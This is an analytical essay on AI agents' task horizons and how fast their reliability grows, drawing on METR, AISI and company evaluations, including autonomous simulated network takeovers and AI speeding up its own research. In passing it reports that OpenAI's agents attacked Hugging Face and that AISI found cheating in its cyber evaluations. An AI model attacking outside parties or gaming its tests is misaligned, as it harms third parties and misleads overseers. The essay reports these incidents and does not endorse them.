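Some of the gap may come from measuring task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google estimated how long their own researchers would need, a ten-hour METR task might count as one hour in their estimates. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, a delay of only six or seven months if horizons double every 3.6 months. Naam acknowledges this difference but replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. That is fair, but a factor of ten would still account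 for most of each gap on a logarithmic scale. If experts are only three times faster, gaps of 11 and 14 remain.

The companies and METR also count success differently. Every METR task has a solution, at least in principle, but a researcher may ask for something impossible or leave out a detail the agent needs. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's average slope, these impossible requests would shorten the agent's 50% horizon by only a third but its 80% horizon by almost four-fifths. Naam says uncertainty about his own adjustment does not change his main conclusions much.

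People do not reach 80% success on long tasks either. Hamilton's curve for people implies an 80% horizon of roughly four minutes. This figure understates people's ability, since METR says many of them failed for reasons that do not apply to models. Still, an 80% horizon of 9 or 16 minutes is not obviously a poor result.

An agent with a short 80% horizon can still be useful to someone who can check its work. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its staff. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. These choices were hypothetical, and the researchers work for the company that makes the agents.

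Naam accepts that a constant gap would only delay the trend, since even a hundredfold difference is about seven doublings. His conclusion therefore depends on the gap widening. He infers that it is widening from OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

Four months is a short time to measure this growth, since horizons would double only about once in that period on METR's trend. Those months were also unusual at OpenAI. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI shut down the system its researchers used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. From August, researchers could run GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, only in more secure environments, and some moved their work to other models. These changes may have affected which tasks researchers delegated and how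 likely the agents were to complete them. So far, Naam has good evidence that agents' horizons on real work are much shorter than the graphs suggest, but only weak evidence that they are growing more slowly.

### Tasks that need judgment

Slower growth is most likely in work where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

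In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff, or if the statements cover different sets of models. At OpenAI, the success rate for building environments to train and test models was only 29%, which also suggests that this kind of work is still difficult for agents.

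The change over the year is real progress if the ratings are sound, but we cannot convert it into a doubling time. This is because nobody knows how much agents must improve to move from "clearly below" to "borderline above", or how much more they must improve to be reliably useful. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Even a few judgments can determine whether a long project succeeds. Suppose a research project needs 200 coding steps, which an agent gets right 99.9% of the time, and five decisions about what to try next, which it gets right 60% of the time. The project succeeds about 6% of the time. Perfect coding would raise that to only 8%, but getting 90% of the decisions right would raise it to 48%.

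## Whether rising reliability makes task horizons grow faster than exponentially

Halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, so horizons grow exponentially if developers halve the error rate at regular intervals. If they instead raise reliability by the same number of percentage points each year, the error rate reaches zero on a particular date, and the horizon grows without limit as that date approaches. This hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

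The table compares the two patterns for an agent that starts with 96% per-step reliability.

| Time | 50% horizon if the error rate halves every year | 50% horizon if reliability rises one percentage point a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 steps | 17 steps |
| 1 year | 34 | 23 |
| 2 years | 69 | 34 |
| 3 years | 138 | 69 |
| 3.9 years | 258 | 693 |
| 4 years | 277 | unlimited |

If per-step reliability rises by a constant number of percentage points each year, the task horizon is shorter than it would be under exponential growth for most of the period, and overtakes it only in the last four months. A few years of unremarkable growth would therefore not rule out hyperbolic growth.

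METR's results, however, fit an error rate that halves at regular intervals better than one that falls in a straight line. If the rate of fatal errors in Ord's model had fallen in a straight line between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, o1 would have had a horizon of about ten minutes and GPT-5 one of 23 minutes. METR measured 40 minutes and about three hours. Steady halving would have given 90 minutes and five hours, which are too high but much closer in proportion. Growth in horizons has therefore been roughly exponential, with some acceleration.

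Both patterns would stop if developers could not reduce the error rate below some minimum. If one fatal error per 1,000 hours of human work were unavoidable, the 50% horizon could never exceed 693 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Such errors would make up less than 2% of Opus 4.6's fatal errors, too few to detect in METR's results yet.

### Whether a general AI would have an unlimited horizon

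The best-known argument for superexponential growth considers an AI that is better than people at every task, however long. Its success rate would not drop to 50% at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers can build such an AI in a finite time, growth must become superexponential at some point. One of the original METR study's main authors calls this a "good argument" (METR, 2026).

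Critics reply that the argument assumes its conclusion. If developers can reach such an AI only through superexponential growth, that may mean growth will be superexponential, or it may mean they will not reach it on the present course. An AI could also be far better than people and still have a finite horizon of thousands or millions of years. Even if the argument is right, growth could stay exponential until the last few doublings, so the argument is of little use for forecasting the next few years.

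Another objection, similar to LeCun's argument, is that success approaches zero on long enough tasks if every step carries some minimum risk of an unrecoverable error. But a horizon can be unlimited if the average number of fatal errors per task stays below 0.69 for the 50% horizon, or 0.22 for the 80% horizon, however long the task is. That could happen if the hazard rate fell fast enough as the agent worked. In the Weibull curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's results, the hazard rate does not fall that fast, so the average number of fatal errors grows without limit as tasks get longer.

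The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, defends the argument with a thought experiment about a human programmer who works 100 times faster than normal and so could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed. If the attempts were independent and the programmer could recognise a success, a 1.6% chance per attempt would give an 80% chance of completing the task. At a million times normal speed, a chance of less than two in a million per attempt would give the same result. On this basis, the group thinks an unlimited horizon is likely but not certain.

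METR's data on people suggest a very long horizon rather than an unlimited one. On Hamilton's curve for people, the success rate falls to 1.6% at about 190 hours. If only one attempt had to succeed, 100 attempts would give an 80% horizon of 190 hours, and a million would extend it to a little over two years of full-time work. The curve extends far beyond the data and probably understates what people can do. But the attempts would not be fully independent, since a programmer who misunderstood the task would probably misunderstand it every time.

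### Whether long tasks get easier to extend

Going from one-year to ten-year tasks may be easier than going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks. The AI Futures Project argues that very short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, whereas very long ones depend on planning, dividing up work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. An agent uses these skills repeatedly during a long project, and they transfer between projects better than specialised knowledge does. Improving them could therefore lengthen the horizon several times over.

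One of the group's forecasters expects a substantial effect only once horizons reach weeks or months. In this forecaster's experience, a four-month project needs much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, and this difference is greater than the one between a four-hour task and a one-hour task. The group acknowledges that this is an intuition. METR's results up to early 2026 could not test the claim, because the longest horizon measured by then was about 12 hours.

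Success on short jobs may be a poor guide to how AI will do on long ones. Employers sometimes hire people for years after a week's trial, because those who do well for a week usually do well for longer. AI agents can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. METR's longer tasks are more like the trials than the jobs, because they are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. For that reason, the METR author says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, with or without a manager's feedback.

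A different explanation of why long tasks are hard gives no reason for later doublings to be easier. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* suggests that an agent may fail because of the hardest part of a task, not because small risks add up. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include a very hard one. In Hilton's model, the task draws one random number for each of its n parts, and the AI draws m numbers from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if its highest number exceeds the task's highest. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is m/(m + n).

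An AI with m = 8 therefore completes half of all eight-part tasks and a third of sixteen-part ones. Doubling its horizon always requires doubling m, whether the horizon goes from one hour to two or from one year to two. If developers double m at regular intervals, growth stays exponential. Hilton's formula is METR's logistic curve with a slope b of 1. The average slope on METR's original tasks was close to that, at 0.87, so METR's results fit the formula reasonably well.

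Better error recovery could also lengthen horizons, because an agent's effective error rate is its raw error rate multiplied by the share of errors it doesn't repair. If both halve every eight months, the horizon doubles every four months, which is faster but still exponential. If the raw error rate instead stays constant and the share of errors repaired rises by ten percentage points a year, starting from 50%, the horizon grows 1.25-fold in the first year, 1.33-fold in the second, 1.5-fold in the third and twofold in the fourth. It would become unlimited in the fifth year only if the agent could repair every error, and some errors can't be repaired.

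Agents might also start to recover from errors better after a period when only their raw accuracy was improving. The doubling time would then shorten once and stay constant, but forecasters could easily mistake this change for the start of superexponential growth.

### Horizons relative to human success

METR measures task horizons at a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%. An alternative is to measure the task length up to which an AI does better than people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. If the AI starts ahead but its success rate falls more steeply than the human rate, the two curves eventually cross at a length called the AI's human-relative horizon. This horizon grows towards infinity as the AI's curve flattens towards the human slope, and an AI that starts ahead and declines no faster than people stays ahead at every length.

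But a flatter curve can also mean worse performance on short tasks. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope b of 0.5, and four AI agents all have a 50% horizon of five hours but different slopes.

| Slope of the agent's curve | Success on 15-minute tasks | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 93% | 25 hours |
| 0.7 | 89% | 100 hours |
| 0.6 | 86% | 2,100 hours |
| 0.5 | 82% | unlimited |

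The agent with the unlimited horizon is the worst of the four at 15-minute tasks and no better than the others at five-hour ones. It outperforms them only on tasks longer than five hours, where test results are scarcest.

An analyst who applied this definition to METR's original results for Claude Opus 4.5 got a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, but did not take the number literally. The same method gives 36 minutes if better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The analyst argued that human-relative horizons grow hyperbolically even while METR's own measure grows exponentially. But the trend towards flatter curves was statistically significant across companies only after Opus 4.5 was added to the data, and METR later found that a single slope for all models predicted results best, so much of the apparent flattening may be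 noise.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project models superexponential growth in its forecasts with one number, d, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. (This d is unrelated to the d in the recovery formula.) If the first doubling takes time T, the second takes dT, the third d²T, and so on. When d is below 1, these times add up to T/(1 − d), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes unlimited after 50 months if d is 0.92, and after about 27 months if d is 0.85.

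The agent whose reliability rose by one percentage point a year follows the same formula with d at 0.5. Its first doubling took two years, the next took one, and the whole infinite series was complete after four. The group usually sets d to 0.92, which makes doubling times shrink much more slowly.

The model measures each doubling by how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) must grow to reach it. The times above assume that effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate. If AI speeds up research, effective compute will grow faster and the doublings will come even sooner, but the model treats that as a separate effect.

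The next table starts from a 12-hour horizon and a first doubling of four months, and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Horizon | d = 1 (exponential) | d = 0.92 | d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 15 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| One year of work | 30 months | 23 months | 19 months |
| 125 years of work | 57 months | 35 months | 24 months |
| Unlimited | never | 50 months | 27 months |

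For about the first year, the three curves are so close that it would be hard to tell them apart using METR's measurements. But they reach the very long horizons that forecasters associate with fully automated programming years apart.

The forecasts therefore depend heavily on d. According to the METR author, the choice of d can move the first AI that fully automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on the right value. With the model's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 postpones superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match the *AI 2027* scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 postpones it from December 2027 to November 2034.

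### The dispute over the model and the data

An earlier version of the model gave a 45% weight to superexponential growth, with d at 0.9. In June 2025, the blogger titotal argued that this weight had little theoretical or empirical support and that many different curves fitted the past data equally well. The formula T/(1 − d) also leaves out the present horizon, so cutting that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds would not change the date on which it becomes unlimited.

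The authors replied that a shorter horizon should come with a longer doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If d is 0.92 and doubling a 15-minute horizon takes four months, doubling a 15-nanosecond one would take more than six years, and the horizon would become unlimited after 82 years instead of 50 months. This answers the objection, but the forecast then depends on knowing the current doubling time. METR's estimates of it range from about three to seven months, which, with d at 0.92, would put an unlimited horizon three to seven years away.

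titotal also found mistakes in the model. Correcting these delayed its median date for an AI that could outperform the best engineers at coding by about nine months. All the corrections together, including some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The authors conceded that their thinking about superexponential growth had been underdeveloped. After working on it further, though, they decided that 45% had been too low a weight.

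Hilton thinks it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential curve fitted to METR's 50% horizons. A forecaster at AI Futures mostly agreed with him about the data and said the group relied mainly on its theoretical arguments. Hilton had also been sceptical of those arguments, especially the idea that people have general skills that let them complete projects of any length. He did not extend this scepticism to acceleration caused by AI doing AI research.

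The data are weak partly because a single model can change the answer. A curve with a constant d that passes through the horizons of GPT-4, o1 and Opus 4.6 gives a d of about 0.84 and unlimited horizons in spring 2027. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was five hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, d is about 0.92 and the date moves to early 2030. The 2027 curve already looks wrong, because it implies that horizons would be doubling every three weeks by November 2026, while METR's update that month gave a doubling time of 3.6 months.

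Exponential growth that sped up once, around the end of 2024, fits these models about as well. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizable share of computing power. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown, but growth could still slow in 2027.

Epoch AI compared eight curve shapes on its measures of AI ability, ranging from a constant rate of progress to much faster growth. In one version of the test, it filled in the days between record-setting releases so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress. Its main conclusions held in every version. This makes the speed-up more credible, but it could be a single change of pace rather than a continuing acceleration.

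### METR's report on Anthropic

AI progress might also accelerate because AI helps with the research. In November 2026, after 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was less precise, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

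METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

This is evidence of feedback from AI research, not of horizon doublings getting easier. The AI Futures Project itself expects a capability index of this kind to rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, even if horizons grow superexponentially. So if the index is rising faster, effective compute is probably growing faster, as we would expect if AI were speeding up research.

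Feedback can still produce the same curve as a low d. If each doubling of the horizon made research about 9% faster, the next doubling would take 92% as long. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, research would become about 1.3 times as fast in a year. Anthropic's speed-up was larger, and the podcast host Rodriguez says the line of test scores suddenly got about twice as steep around October 2025. A single change like that would halve the doubling time once, but growth would still be exponential. Growth would become superexponential only if the speed-up kept increasing, which METR considers possible.

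Ord attributes part of the apparent acceleration to the size of Claude Mythos Preview's training run, since a much larger run usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for this, he puts the acceleration at about 1.4-fold. METR repeated its analysis with different methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and nearly every version showed an acceleration close to twofold. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had removed from the public report, leaving only the scores.

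Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. METR acknowledges that its index covers only easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

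Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the evidence was commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says "it's hard to say exactly how much". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements.

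In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. But if the estimate were even roughly right and progress only doubled, something other than staff time must be limiting research, perhaps the computing power available for experiments. Such a bottleneck could keep the feedback from AI to AI research from producing ever faster growth. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

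## How long a fixed task takes to go from rare to routine success

As horizons double, newer agents complete a task of a given length more often. We can estimate how many months it takes to go from rare success (10%) to routine success (90%) from the doubling time and the shape of the curve of success rate against task length.

### Counting the doublings

If the hazard rate is constant, agents succeed 10% of the time at a task that takes a person a 40-hour working week when their 50% horizon reaches 12 hours, about where METR put Claude Opus 4.6. They succeed 90% of the time when the horizon reaches 263 hours. Going from 10% to 90% success takes the same 22-fold increase in horizon, or 4.45 doublings, for a task of any length.

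In a Weibull curve, the ratio of task length to horizon is raised to the power k, so a fixed task needs 4.45/k doublings of the horizon to go from rare to routine success. If k is 0.6, that is 7.4 doublings.

For a task to go from 10% to 90% success on METR's logistic curve, the odds of success must rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by 2^b, where b is the slope of the log-odds against the log of the horizon, so the change takes log₂(81)/b doublings. The same slope makes the 50% horizon 4^(1/b) times as long as the 80% horizon. If that ratio is five, the change takes 7.4 doublings, and if it is ten, 10.5. METR's results for Opus 4.6 give a ratio of about five with the slope common to all models and about ten with the model's own slope.

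| Curve | Doublings, 10% to 50% | Doublings, 50% to 90% | Total time if horizons double every 3.6 months | Total time if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 1.7 | 2.7 | 16 months | 31 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 27 months | 52 months |
| Logistic, 50% horizon 5 times the 80% horizon | 3.7 | 3.7 | 26 months | 52 months |
| Logistic, 50% horizon 10 times the 80% horizon | 5.3 | 5.3 | 38 months | 74 months |

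The estimates range from 16 months to about six years, and the shape of the curve affects them about as much as the doubling time does. Superexponential growth would shorten them somewhat. For example, if the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 92% as long as the one before, the estimate in the third row would fall from 26 months to 21.

### Why a flatter curve means a slower change

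The flattest curve in the table gives the slowest change because an agent on it succeeds more often at tasks longer than its horizon but fails more often at shorter ones. Agents on this curve complete 10% of 40-hour tasks when their horizon is only about one hour, which is shorter than they would need under a constant hazard rate. They don't reach 90% until their horizon is about 1,540 hours, nearly six times the horizon needed under a constant hazard rate.

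These curves show averages over groups of tasks, and the success rate on a single task can rise faster than the average for its group. Suppose again that half the tasks of each length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each task goes from 10% to 90% success after 4.45 doublings of its half-life, but the group's average takes 6.3 doublings because success rises earlier on the easy tasks than on the hard ones.

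We can make a rough estimate for single tasks from METR's finding that GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. With METR's average slope, each doubling of the horizon raises success on such tasks by about 15 percentage points, so about 15% of them go from failure to success per doubling. If a third are partway through the change at any time, each must spend about 33/15, or 2.2, doublings there. (In the same way, if a shop has 30 customers inside and 15 arrive each hour, they must stay for two hours on average.)

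On this estimate, a single task takes about eight months to go from rare to routine success if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about 15 months if they double every seven. Allowing for luck in METR's six runs per task hardly changes the result. If each task had followed the constant-hazard curve, well over half of the tasks would have had mixed results. The estimate comes from one model and a narrow range of task lengths, so it needs checking against tasks that researchers have tracked across successive models.

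### Single tasks on METR's test

METR published success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which was released about three months later, on six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete. Two tasks rose from 25%, one to 86% and the other to 100%, and a third rose from 50% to 100%. Of the three that Opus 4.5 had never completed, one rose to 83%, one rose to 100%, and one stayed at zero.

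The horizon only slightly more than doubled between these models. At the average slope for groups of tasks, one doubling would raise a 25% success rate to about 38%. If a single task needs only 2.2 doublings to go from rare to routine success, one doubling would raise the same 25% rate to about 70%, which is much closer to what happened.

But METR published these tasks because Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on them. Leaving out all public tasks cuts its 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of that difference comes from optimisation tasks in AI research, which Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

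The rates also rest on few attempts, typically about eight per task. An agent with a 20% chance of success would fail all eight about one time in six, so some of the jumps that appear to start from zero may have started higher. The six tasks are good evidence that the success rate can cross most of the range in one release, but they can't show how often this happens.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

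The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several generations of models on the same long task, called "The Last Ones". An agent starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

No model had completed the attack before April 2026. Then AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs.

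In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, reported that the best US models finished 6 and 7 of 10 runs, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished one. AISI does not seem to have published a newer result on this attack by late November.

The average of 16 completed steps is enough to forecast how often Opus 4.6 would finish all 32, if every step has the same chance p of success and a run ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then p + p² + … + p³², which equals 16 when p is 95.3%. The chance of completing all 32 steps is p³², or 22%. The next table compares this kind of forecast with the results.

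| Model | Average steps completed | Forecast if steps are equally hard | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 8% | none reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Best US models (July) | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Each row alone is weak evidence, because an agent with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. But the forecast is too high for every model with a reported result. Excluding GLM-5.2, it predicts about 25 completions in 50 runs, while the models completed 17. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

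### How one hard step misleads the forecast

A single hard step could produce this pattern. Suppose an agent gets the 18th step right only 5% of the time and each of the other 31 steps right 99% of the time. It would complete 16 steps on average, like Opus 4.6, yet finish fewer than 4% of its runs.

If the next model got the 18th step right half the time and were no better at anything else, it would average 21 steps and finish 37% of its runs, close to Mythos Preview's results in April. A model that got that step right 95% of the time would average 27 steps and finish 70% of its runs, much like the best models in July. The example's numbers are invented, and several fairly hard steps could have the same effect. Still, improvement on one step is enough to account for most of the rise.

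The equal-steps forecast therefore overestimates Opus 4.6's chance of finishing and underestimates the next model's improvement. If the steps were equally hard, going from 16 to 22 steps would only roughly double the success rate, from 22% to 46%. In the example with one hard step, the success rate rises tenfold.

Declining accuracy over a long run could also explain why models get far into a task but seldom finish it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that it can't tell from such records whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't keep a long operation going. Testers could find out by starting fresh runs just before and just after the step where the model stalled. A model that lacks the skill would still fail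 at that step, while one that only loses its way in long runs would get past it.

The number of steps in an attack is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Another of AISI's simulations, "Cooling Tower", in which the target is an industrial control system, has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview's 22 steps in the longer attack imply a per-step reliability of 97.6%, which would let it finish seven steps 84% of the time. But in April it never completed Cooling Tower, because it got stuck on the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. The later version completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs.

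### Predicted and observed speed

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and by May the later version of Mythos Preview was completing the 32-step attack in 60% of its runs. Opus 4.6's true success rate may have been above zero. If it was 10% and horizons double every 3.6 months, reaching 60% should take about 16 months by METR's average slope, eight with a constant hazard rate, and a little under five by the single-task estimate of 2.2 doublings. It actually took about three months, so the single-task estimate is the closest, though still too long.

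With only ten runs per model, luck can change the results a lot. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of finishing each run, their results would still differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs in the first results, but AISI's post later in May listed 3 of 10. The change from no completions to more than half is too large to be luck, but its exact speed is uncertain.

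These results also don't show that the attack is routine for any model. An agent with a 90% success rate would finish seven or fewer of ten runs only about 7% of the time, so the best models in July probably had a lower success rate than that. AISI's network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize agents for setting off alarms. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skills it meant to test.

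Success on groups of tasks seems to rise more slowly, as the curves predict. At OpenAI, agents' unaided success on researchers' tasks roughly doubled or more between March and October 2026. The log odds of success rose by 1.05 for two-to-four-hour tasks and 1.28 for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Going from 10% to 90% success requires a rise of 4.39, which at the same pace would take about 29 months for the shorter tasks and 24 for the longer ones. Both are close to the 26 months in the table for an ordinary logistic curve.

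If that pace continued, both groups would reach 90% in early 2028. But they may never reach that level if more than 10% of the researchers' requests are impossible or leave out something the agent needs. The projection also depends on the scale. Under a constant hazard rate, the same OpenAI figures imply that going from 10% to 90% would take nearly three years.

Success rates rose faster on AISI's hardest short hacking challenges than on OpenAI's tasks. No model could complete any of these expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. With METR's average slope and a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 10% to 73% would take 19 months. The difference may arise because AISI groups these challenges by the expertise they require instead of by length. If this makes them more similar in difficulty, their average success rate should rise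 more like that of a single task.

### When one release crosses most of the range

A new model that only doubles the horizon cannot take a task from rare to routine success. One doubling raises a 10% success rate to 32% under a constant hazard rate, or to 17% on METR's average slope. A larger jump in one release requires several doublings at once or a big improvement in whatever was holding the agent back.

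If one step is responsible for the jump, the reliability of the other steps limits its size. In the 32-step attack, an agent that gets each of the other 31 steps right 99% of the time has a 73% chance of completing them all, so even perfect performance on the 18th step can't raise its overall success rate above that. To reach 90%, developers would also have to cut the error rate on the other steps to about a third of its current level, which would take nearly six months if horizons doubled every 3.6 months. The success rate on a task can therefore rise from almost zero to more than half in one release and then improve gradually.

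An agent may also lack more than one of the skills a task requires. Suppose it can't do two of the steps, and developers fix one in the spring and the other in the autumn. The success rate stays at zero all summer, although the agent is much closer to completing the task. If the other steps are reliable, the autumn release then raises the success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to biology in its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models. It expects a marked change in ability only when success on each step passes a fairly high threshold. OpenAI set the threshold at 30% for one test, in which a model must pick out the designed protein that will bind to its target. GPT-5.4 scored 3.5%, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. With no steady trend in these scores, it is hard to predict when a model will pass 30%.

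An agent sometimes goes from rare to routine success on a task without a new model. AISI's standard test of short hacking tasks allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt. With that limit, GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six tasks estimated to take experts more than eight hours. Without the limit, it also completed the sixth every time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising such limits changes both which tasks agents can complete and how fast the best models seem to improve. Success that looks rare under a low token limit can therefore already be routine for someone willing to pay for longer runs.

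It is harder to establish how common such jumps are across many tasks. The testing company Irregular gave OpenAI's models 226 hacking challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86. Astra therefore solved at least 52 of the 192 challenges that Sol had not, or 27%. The success rate rose from 15% to 38%, which corresponds to about two doublings on METR's average slope. These totals do not show how reliably Astra solves each challenge, so some of the newly solved ones may still be far from routine. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

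## How reliable an agent must be to do harm

An employer usually needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time, whereas someone who wants to do harm may need only one success. Researchers have a measure for each need. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every try succeeds with probability s, independently of the others:

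pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = sᵏ

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. The same agent has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

Programmers already used pass@k to measure success at writing code, because automatic tests can find one working program among many failures. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer expects the right answer.

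### One success in twenty tries, or twenty in twenty

GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks when given one try, but completed 25% eight times in a row, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Newer agents show a similar drop on harder tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on banking requests whose rules are spread over about 700 documents. The best agent completed 25.5% of the requests on one try, and no agent completed more than 13.4% four times in a row. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents were two to three times as likely to succeed at least once in three tries as to succeed all three times.

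Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave each of 18 models 20 tries at 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A try counted as a success only if the agent made every required change to the company's records and no others.

| Model | Average success on one try | Tasks solved at least once in 20 tries | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
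| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 91% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 71% | 46% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57% | 94% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 89% | 7% |

(For most models, Li and colleagues' own estimates of pass^20 are up to five points higher than the last column, because they give some credit for tasks solved 18 or 19 times.)

An employer would choose Claude Opus 5, which solved nearly half the tasks every time. But Opus 5 never solved 106 of the tasks, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3, a less reliable model that anyone can download. Someone who could keep trying and could recognise a success would do better with Kimi-K3.

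*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a pass@k score, such as pass@20, describes the model as it is and neither predicts nor limits its performance after more training. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further in their test environment, its average success rate rose from 52% to 61%.

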